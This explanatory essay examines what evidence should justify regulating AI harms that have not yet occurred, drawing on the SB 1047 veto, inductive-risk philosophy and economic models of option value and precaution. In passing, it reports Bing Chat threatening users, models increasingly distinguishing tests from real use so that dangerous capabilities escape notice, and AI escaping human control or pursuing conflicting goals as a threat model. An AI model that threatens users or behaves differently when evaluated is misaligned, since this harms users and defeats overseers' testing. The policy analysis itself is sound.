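# How Much Evidence Should Be Required Before Acting on AI Harms That Have Not Yet Occurred

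## The dispute over waiting for measured harm

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly because of harm it has already done, such as scams that use cloned voices, where investigators can count the victims. Other rules, in force or proposed, aim at harm that nobody has seen yet, such as an AI system that helps a novice build a biological weapon, or one that escapes the control of the people running it. The case for those rules comes from argument, models and laboratory tests. A harm that has this kind of support but has not been measured in the real world is a *speculative harm*. The label describes only the state of the evidence, and some speculative harms later prove real.

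People who agree that AI needs rules still disagree about how strong the evidence for a harm that has not yet occurred must be before a government acts. The *evidence threshold* is the strength of evidence, often a probability, at which acting becomes better than not acting. A high threshold leads to more *missed warnings*, which are real harms that nobody acted on in time despite signs of them, while a low one leads to more *false alarms*, which are warnings that people believed or acted on although the harm was not real or not serious. A false alarm can leave in place a law that hampers useful products and protects no one, and a missed warning can result in damage that no later law repairs.

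### The veto of SB 1047

The dispute came to a head in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against what it called "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the work. Supporters thought the bill was modest. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it contained no licensing scheme.

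The bill's opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress (Roll Call, 2024). One of the eight, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, set out the objections in an August 7 letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and cited a paper on open models by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. She contrasted such "hypothetical" risks with "demonstrable" ones, including misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes (images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen).

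Lofgren also objected that the bill tied a developer's liability to official guidance and standard safety tests that did not yet exist, so a developer could not have known whether it had complied. This objection would apply even if the danger were real.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from an industry coalition, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a large general-purpose model to cause mass casualties.

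Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Newsom objected mostly to the bill's method of selecting models by the cost and quantity of computation used to build them. Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public false confidence while burdening harmless uses of large systems. The evidence Newsom asked for concerned which systems are risky and where capabilities are heading. This standard is less demanding than the coalition's because researchers can collect such evidence before anyone is harmed.

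In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom turned to outside experts for help with guardrails. This help was to include an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most capable models, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Courthouse News named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley among the experts. Newsom signed a later AI bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, according to the date given by Representative Doris Matsui (2025).

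### The case for waiting

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics, including Li, Bommasani and Arora, published a short statement of principle, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. It held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard, because a major law may do more harm than good if its makers do not understand the risk it addresses. The statement does not define "highly committal". The natural reading is a rule that costs a lot and is hard to undo, which would mean the high standard applies only to some rules. The statement also calls for quite a lot of other action straight away, including laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities and a system for reporting misuse.

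They most want evidence about *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a would-be poisoner can find a recipe with a search engine, a chatbot that supplies the same recipe adds little risk, and a rule about chatbots would prevent little harm.

But the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with older technology such as search engines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, that some AI companies use a looser comparison and consider how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models or other technologies. On that baseline, ten successive releases could each add little risk, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

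Casado (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, defines marginal risk more narrowly. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he uses the term for a new class of risk that demands a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. He argues that regulators should keep to existing rules until they understand such risks. A large increase in an old danger, such as fraud, would not obviously qualify. He cites two warnings that he considers false alarms: that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election. These are fair examples, but an opponent of new rules chose them, and two cases cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be wrong.

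Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seventeen, and Kapoor object more fundamentally to using probabilities at all. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of them. Nobody can run that check for a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, because there are no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore dismiss estimates of AGI risk as "not meaningful" in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage that their critics Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the *precautionary principle*, the family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it.

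Those who would wait for measured harm are right that nobody can calibrate estimates of how likely these harms are. But that applies equally to estimates near zero, which have no past data behind them either. The lack of data justifies waiting only if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict something when no usable estimate exists. Many people hold that premise, and it may be a good one in a free society, but it is a view about liberty and the costs of regulation that the absence of data does not establish.

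Narayanan and Kapoor have since proposed an alternative to restriction. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Their later essay for the institute discusses what they call extraordinary government intervention. In a passage that the commentator Stephen Downes quotes, they say one feature of such intervention is that it restricts activity because of anticipated harms "rather than realized or demonstrated ones". Their main example is nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. They consider it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and they prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. They warn that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience will end up taking the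 extraordinary measures anyway.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November, give the most recent statement of the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it to get early warning. They think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will limit the pace of change in society. So they want serious reform of institutions, and a broad set of defences in which resilience "must become central".

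This position concerns which responses are worth paying for when nobody can predict well, and people can hold it without believing that the dangers are remote. Its practical advantage is that it favors measures such as better software security, which also protects against ordinary criminals and so needs less proof about AI to justify. The position is weakest for harms so fast or so large that nobody gets the chance to recover.

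### Missing evidence as a reason to act

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence should guide policy, but they regard the evidence now available as a skewed sample. They think a government that waits for more evidence of the same kind will keep overlooking the same things.

Part of the skew comes from what companies choose to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that occasionally turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers could not learn which technical or organisational choices had caused it.

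Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily detect openly prejudiced statements from a language model and train it to stop making them. Subtler associations between groups of people and words survive that training and are much harder to measure. Even tests that seem relevant can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study in which many benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

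A clean record can also mislead, because it is weak evidence against a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of those successes. The example cannot show that AI will cause such a disaster, and many machines with clean records keep working.

Critics also object to the influence of companies with a financial interest in AI rules. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by number of accepted papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field. Casper and colleagues make the same criticism of the statement by the seventeen academics. Five of them had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founders' roles at World Labs and Databricks, and the original text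 mentioned none of these ties. A note in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not say which. The critics also cite the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which responded to warnings by calling for more research.

Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. Similarly, if the record is biased, as the broader charge holds, a lack of recorded harm is weaker evidence that no harm occurred. Nobody can work out from the bias, however, how much harm the record leaves out.

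Casper and colleagues build on this charge with a distinction that is more useful than the charge itself. A *substantive rule* limits what developers may build or release, while a *process rule* governs how they work, for example by requiring them to test, document or report. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a mandatory nutrition label is a process rule. They grant that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. The same ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing information.

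The critics list fifteen process measures that a legislature could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. Some would require developers to register their most advanced systems with a government body, assess the risks and allow an independent assessment, monitor how people use a system after release, and report serious incidents promptly. Others would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare one developer's safety documents with those of its peers. By the critics' count in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one of the fifteen, a government AI institute.

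Most of the list concerns paperwork because companies have an incentive not to record dangers. If an engineer describes a hazard in an email and someone later sues, the email becomes evidence against the company, so lawyers commonly advise staff not to put such things in writing. Without a duty to document dangers, some of the evidence that cautious legislators are waiting for is never created. Requiring developers to write risk assessments and show them to regulators and courts removes the advantage of keeping quiet. A developer with thin documents would also compare badly with its competitors.

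Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that fifteen duties would burden developers. They reply that documentation is far less burdensome than restrictions on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments and staged release. This reply is convincing for those three companies but less so for a smaller developer that has made no such commitment, which is presumably why many proposals apply only above some threshold of cost or computing power. The second objection concerns such thresholds, on which Casper and colleagues disagree with Newsom. They agree that computing power could be a poor proxy for danger when deciding what to ban, but a badly drawn threshold for a registration duty would at worst make some firms fill in unnecessary forms.

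The other objection is that reporting duties are a slippery slope, because the information they produce is later used to justify bans. The critics admit that this happens. But they argue that legislators would pass such a ban only because the information had persuaded them, and the critics find it hard to see why a democracy should protect itself from information about the products it uses. That is a strong reply to anyone who has been asking for evidence-based policy. It is a weaker reply to concerns about lawsuits, since a company can pay heavily in court for an honest internal document without any legislator having considered the matter.

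SB 1047 shows that the line between process and substantive regulation can be blurry. The newsletter Transformer described the bill as requiring companies to write and follow safety plans without dictating their contents, which sounds like process regulation. But Lofgren objected most sharply to liability for other people's misuse of a model and to a compulsory "kill switch", which are both substantive. Casper and colleagues ask only that developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure, so someone could fully accept their distinction and still have vetoed the bill.

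### The evidence dilemma and the common ground

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or damaging measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed to AI harms if they wait for conclusive data.

This account attributes the dilemma to limited scientific understanding and unequal access to information. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards. Developers also know things about their training data and internal tests that outsiders do not. Competition makes the dilemma worse by putting a company that delays a release for extra testing at a disadvantage. The pace of lawmaking also makes it worse, because a major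 law typically takes years while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. One of the account's examples lends some support to Newsom. Several governments use the amount of computation in training to decide which models a rule covers, but developers can now improve a model's performance by running more computation each time someone uses it, and a threshold based on training may miss that.

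Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write this assessment, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every line, but the overlap is a fair sign that the two camps have moved closer together. The seventeen academics had also shifted their position by then. In 2025 all of them, together with Cuéllar, Chayes and one other colleague, urged governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to encourage testing before release, to monitor harm after release, and to protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used the language of evidence to justify inaction, and this time they listed their company ties. Most of these proposals have a counterpart among the fifteen measures.

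The camps also share an idea about substantive rules. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible future conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Transformer pointed out that this closely resembles an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated sign of danger appears. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must keep the model secure and prevent determined users from extracting the advice. People who disagree about whether models will ever have that capability can still agree on what developers should do if they do.

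Choosing what should trigger action revives the dispute over waiting for measured harm. Those who want to wait would require demonstrated harm. A test result could trigger action earlier, but it is only as good as the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. Transformer argued for passing a framework law early because a legislature that starts work only after the trigger is met might need another two years.

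Those who ask for evidence also do not always agree on which harms have already met the standard. Newsom counted threats to the democratic process, misinformation and deepfakes among "current, rapidly evolving risks", and contrasted the bills that addressed such risks with SB 1047. Lofgren's letter lists misinformation among the dangers for which there is "ample evidence". Less than three months after the veto, Casado cited election deepfakes as a case of fear-mongering and said he knew of no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the presidential vote.

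## How much evidence a decision to act requires

Two legislators can agree on how likely deepfakes are to swing an election and still disagree about a law against them, because one worries more about a useless law and the other about a swung election. Philosophers of science study such disagreements under the name *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### The cost of each mistake

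Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A drug maker needs great confidence that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, while a maker of belt buckles can ship a batch on much weaker evidence that it is sound. Researchers make the same kind of decision when they choose a level of statistical significance. Testing at the usual 5 per cent level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect where none exists. Rudner quoted a textbook passage acknowledging that this figure had no rigid theoretical justification.

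Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept them, and let others decide what to do. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough to give it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis does not specify who will receive it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has already accepted the hypothesis that 90 per cent is the right figure. Still, Jeffrey's division of labour suits regulation well, because experts can estimate how likely a harm is and elected officials can decide how to weigh the mistake of acting needlessly against the mistake of failing to act.

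In practice, experts cannot keep the weighing entirely out of their work. Heather Douglas shows this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver twice and counted different numbers of tumours each time. For the second count, in 1990, a contractor working for the paper industry assembled seven pathologists, who settled the cases they could not agree on by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this recount.

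A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss some cancers, and rules based on those diagnoses will be too weak. Calling every doubtful growth malignant has the opposite effect. Douglas argues that pathologists must consider these consequences when they can foresee them. People who test AI models face similar decisions, such as whether to score a model's half-correct answer to a question about pathogens as dangerous or safe.

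A study's size also affects what it can detect. The Dow study had about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an increase in cancer of one rat in a hundred. Its *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, was low for small effects. Larger groups would have reduced both kinds of mistake, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so a finding of "no effect" at the lowest dose was partly a result of the limited budget.

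### A threshold for acting now or never

Rudner's point can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose that a harm would cost society an amount L and will occur with probability p. A rule against it costs C and averts a share e of the loss. Without the rule, the expected loss is pL. With the rule, society pays C whatever happens and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The rule is the better choice when

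p > C / (eL)

If a rule costs 1 unit and would halve a loss of 100, then C = 1, L = 100 and e = 0.5, and the threshold is 2 per cent. A government that thought the warning 95 per cent likely to be wrong should still adopt the rule.

Insisting on measured harm in effect sets the threshold near 100 per cent for every rule, which is right only for a rule that costs almost as much as it could save. But sceptics can also draw some good arguments from the formula. If the same rule averted only 2 per cent of the loss, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, so a vast danger does not by itself justify a rule that does little to reduce it. The loss (L) should also include only marginal risk. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about the bill's cost (C) and effectiveness (e), so people who agreed on the probability of harm (p) could still vote differently.

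### What changes when a government can wait

A legislature that declines to act this year can usually act next year, when it may know more. The *option value of waiting* is the benefit of keeping that choice open. But some of the damage may happen while the legislature waits.

Suppose that one period's delay reveals for certain whether the harm is real, but forfeits a share d of the loss that the rule could have averted. If the harm is real, the government pays for the rule either way, and delay costs it deL. If the harm is not real, acting now wastes C. Acting now is therefore better when p × deL is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

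p / (1 − p) > C / (deL)

The left-hand side is the odds that the harm is real. With the same rule and loss as before, if delay forfeits a tenth of the protection (d = 0.1), the odds must exceed 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent. If delay forfeits nine-tenths (d = 0.9), they must exceed 1 to 45, or about 2 per cent. A government that put the danger at 10 per cent should therefore wait in the first case and act at once in the second. For election deepfakes, d depends on how far ahead one looks, because a law passed the week after a vote comes too late for that election but can still protect later ones.

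The waiting formula relies on several assumptions, including that late action is still worth its cost. In this example, that holds as long as d is below 0.98. Above 0.98, the government must choose between acting now and not acting at all, and the 2 per cent threshold applies.

The formula also assumes that delay will reveal whether the harm is real. Suppose instead that testing detects only half of real harms but never raises a false alarm. With d = 0.1, the threshold for acting now drops from 17 per cent to about 3.6 per cent, because a clean result no longer rules out the danger. If nobody will learn anything by waiting, it has no advantage over deciding today. This matters a good deal for AI because tests before release can be unreliable.

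A government must also be able and willing to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from research on business investment that a delay counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and can lose only a limited amount. A legislature that needs two years to pass a bill, or that expects industry opposition to grow in the meantime, has less of an option than the formula implies.

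Governments can prepare while they wait for more evidence. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should now build up their capacity to govern AI, whether or not they are optimistic about it, because they may lose the chance to act usefully. A government that can respond faster has a smaller d in the formula, so it can reasonably demand more evidence before it restricts anything. Process rules help by making governments more likely to learn something during a delay.

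Finally, the formula assumes that none of the cost of a mistaken rule can be recovered. If a government could recover half of C by repealing the rule once the harm turned out not to be real, the threshold at d = 0.1 would fall from 17 per cent to about 9 per cent. A rule with an expiry date therefore needs less evidence than a permanent one, provided that legislators let it expire and the companies it drove away come back.

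### Irreversible harms and irreversible rules

Environmental economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land, as did the French economist Claude Henry in the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming.

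In that example, preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a promise never to clear the forest is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves precious and clear it if it does not. Clearing the forest today is therefore better only if it brings in more than 230, whereas an owner who overlooked the option of waiting would clear it for anything above 190. The difference of 40 comes entirely from being able to decide later, and even an owner who does not mind risk should take it into account.

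The chance to learn more favours caution here because clearing cannot be undone. With AI, both release and regulation may have effects that cannot be reversed. A developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, but a law may also drive away researchers and investment that never return. The OECD chapter notes the same problem with climate policy, where both the warming and the money spent to prevent it may be unrecoverable. The argument from option value therefore has to be applied to both sides, and it counts against whichever act is harder to reverse.

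Even when only the harm is irreversible, the prospect of learning more does not always favour early prevention. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two economies that face the same risk from a substance whose damage builds up with use. Only one expects scientific results about the damage. People in that economy have a reason to postpone sacrifices until they know whether they need them, a strategy Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". But they will also adjust their later consumption to the results, which makes their future more variable and gives them a reason to consume less now.

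Which reason wins depends on two features of people's preferences. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. If v is the utility people get from consumption, the condition is

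−v′′′/v′′ > 2 × (−v′′/v′)

Economists often use utility functions with a single parameter, γ, for relative risk aversion. At consumption x, prudence is then (γ + 1)/x and risk aversion is γ/x, so the condition that prudence be more than twice risk aversion holds only when γ < 1. Many applied models set γ at 1 or more. In those models, expecting better science either leaves prevention today unchanged or reduces it.

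The theorem describes how the right amount of prevention differs between an economy where people expect to learn and one where they do not. It does not imply that the right amount today is zero, but it does undermine the simple rule that uncertainty about an irreversible harm always calls for keeping more options open. Gollier and Treich later wrote that this rule has a "weak economic basis", because other effects, such as the wish to save more for an uncertain future, also matter.

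### Faster or slower adoption of AI

Economists who apply these ideas to AI have given nearly opposite advice about how fast society should adopt it, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may bring a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. A disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives at a random time that doesn't depend on how widely people use the technology. People therefore learn about the risk just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will come.

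In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of ever occurring and, if it does, comes after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one will ever occur falls to about 8 per cent. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

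In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the benefits in the distant future so large that a short delay matters little by comparison. Private companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can improve matters.

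Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that if it is harmful it also causes damage of 4 in each. Without learning, using it is worthwhile only if the probability that it is harmful, p, is below 25 per cent. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that people can stop using it if it is. The expected gain is then 1 − 4p in the first period and 1 − p in the second. If both periods count equally, the total is positive when p is below 40 per cent. Between 25 and 40 per cent, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

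If nobody can reverse adoption, Gans's advice depends on what the planner initially expects of AI. A planner who expects it to be worthwhile should hold back a little, in case bad news arrives too late to act on. One who expects it to do more harm than good may still want to try it on a small scale, because good news would justify expanding. Gans also reworks the model with Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning, which he calls "lab learning", and finds that their case for delay holds again when adoption is irreversible.

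So a policymaker has to ask whether laboratory tests could reveal each harm. Drug trials work because a drug acts on the body in much the same way inside and outside the trial. Gans points out that harms that depend on human behavior are harder to test for, since a new social media algorithm may look harmless until millions use it. The effect of deepfakes on voters is a harm of this kind. The risk that a model could help a novice make a weapon is closer to the drug case, because testers can examine much of it before release.

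Learning by use is a poor strategy when the first clear sign of harm would be a catastrophe. The gain in Gans's example comes from stopping after one bad period, which works only if society can recover from that period. The same limitation applies to Gans's finding, in a separate paper, that liability and other remedies after the fact outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. The prospect of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking damage that would far exceed everything it owns.

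*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by use and by waiting. It recommends a cap on how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Developers in the model know at least as much as the regulator but are too willing to gamble, because they bear only part of the harm or stand to gain more than their share from success. The paper proves that the cap gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways developers might learn or be biased. The cap works because a developer that chooses to go slower than the limit has usually learned something that makes slowing down good for society as well. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway.

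The proof does not establish how high the cap should be. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider it premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But whether a pause was reasonable in 2023 depends on the probabilities and consequences people could have estimated then, not on how events turned out, just as insuring a house can be reasonable even if it never burns down.

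### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles are meant to give decision-makers a rule for when they have no agreed figure for p. The best known is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. This is a weak version because it rules out only one excuse for inaction and still lets a government consider costs.

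The Rio wording is compatible with the thresholds above. For any rule that would do more good than harm if the danger were real, the threshold is below certainty, so a lack of certainty is not enough to reject the rule. But the wording does not specify whether the threshold should be 2 per cent or 60 per cent, so people who disagree about AI can cite it in support of opposing views.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle prescribe action. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 academic conference, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The strongest versions forbid an activity until its backers show that it is safe. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) objects that this requirement treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent" and stops the trial and error through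 which engineers make products safer. This is a serious objection to a general requirement of proof of safety, but it hardly applies to the Rio version.

Thierer also allows exceptions, accepting the most extreme precautionary controls when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly life-threatening. He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. Because he joins these conditions with "or", a catastrophic harm could qualify without being highly probable. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof, since Thierer wants those who allege a risk to demonstrate it with a cost-benefit analysis.

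The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that every option carries some risk, including regulation. A ban on an AI tool for diagnosing cancer protects patients from the tool's mistakes, but it also means doctors will miss some cancers the tool would have caught. A principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both the tool and the ban. Sunstein argued that people who think the principle gives clear guidance are noticing only some of the risks, often the new or frightening ones.

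Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) tries to defend the principle. Steel treats it partly as a requirement that uncertainty not paralyse decisions. To apply the principle, one has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle must not count against it. For example, the principle does not support banning a medical tool if there is equally good evidence that the ban would cause as much harm as the tool. Among consistent precautions, one should choose the least costly.

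This is a good answer to the charge that the principle forbids everything, but it means that anyone applying the principle must now compare harms and evidence. Vague versions don't require that comparison, but they are easy to abuse. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that politicians and industries can use them for demagogy or protectionism.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

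Sunstein did accept a narrower form of precaution against catastrophe, based on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate them.

Maximin also ignores probabilities when they are available. In the running example, the worst outcome with the rule is a loss of 51, which is the cost of 1 plus the half of the damage that still occurs. The worst outcome without the rule is a loss of 100, so maximin favours the rule however unlikely the harm is. If the rule cost 49, its worst outcome would be a loss of 99, and maximin would still favour it, even against a one-in-a-million danger. On the ordinary calculation, a rule that expensive makes sense only if the harm is at least 98 per cent likely.

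Jeffrey called maximin "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He cited a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald that, under weak conditions, someone who follows it behaves like a person who calculates expected values with the least favourable probabilities. Sunstein defends maximin only when a catastrophe is possible, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and removing the worst case does not cost an extreme amount.

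*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), a Lawfare article, argues that AI meets the conditions for maximin. Tokson, a law professor, was answering Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of risks nobody can quantify. He replies that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He concludes that regulating is better than waiting for better numbers if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and he describes SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

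The maximin argument applies only if the risk of catastrophe is nontrivial. Tokson bases this premise on a survey in which most of the AI experts who responded put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more. Maximin provides no way to judge how much weight such estimates deserve as evidence of catastrophic risk.

He also needs the risk to be hard to quantify, yet he argues at length that people can estimate it. He suggests separately estimating the chance that developers build an AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours and the chance that it then destroys us, and multiplying the three. Each estimate could draw on history, for example on cases where invasive species have driven others to extinction. If this method works, it gives a usable p, and maximin is unnecessary. If it is too rough, it gives little help in showing that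 the risk is more than trivial. If a reasonable person could put each of the three chances anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent, a range that extends well below and well above the simple 2 per cent threshold.

The maximin argument for regulation also assumes that regulation improves the worst case. This is plausible for a rule that keeps a dangerous model out of a terrorist's hands, but less clear for a national rule that mainly shifts development to a less careful country. If slower progress in AI could leave the world without a defence against some future pandemic, regulating has a catastrophic worst case too, and maximin no longer clearly favours it.

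Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits of AI it would block outweigh the harms. This concession is sensible, but it means weighing likely harms and benefits again instead of applying maximin. None of these objections refutes his more modest claim that uncertainty alone should not prevent regulation. That claim is close to the Rio principle and does not depend on maximin.

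### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected-value reasoning can justify acting on very weak evidence when the possible loss is enormous. If L in the running example were a trillion instead of 100, the threshold for acting now or never would fall to two in a trillion, and almost any story about the end of the world would justify a rule. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, a name introduced by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can raise the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

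The problem is related to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Jeffrey found the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry against the charge that it cannot succeed. If knowledge is valuable enough, it is rational to look for it even when success is very unlikely. In Jeffrey's made-up example, a chance of one in a thousand was enough. The mugger's promise is suspect because nothing supports it except the mugger's word. A small probability does not seem to be a problem in itself, since few people object to seeking knowledge at such long odds.

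One response is that unsupported claims cancel out. For every claim that an AI model will destroy the world unless a government bans it, someone can make up a claim that the ban will destroy the world, perhaps by preventing the invention of a machine that would have saved it. Without evidence, there is no reason to believe either claim more than the other, so it makes sense to ask for some evidence before including a huge loss in the calculation.

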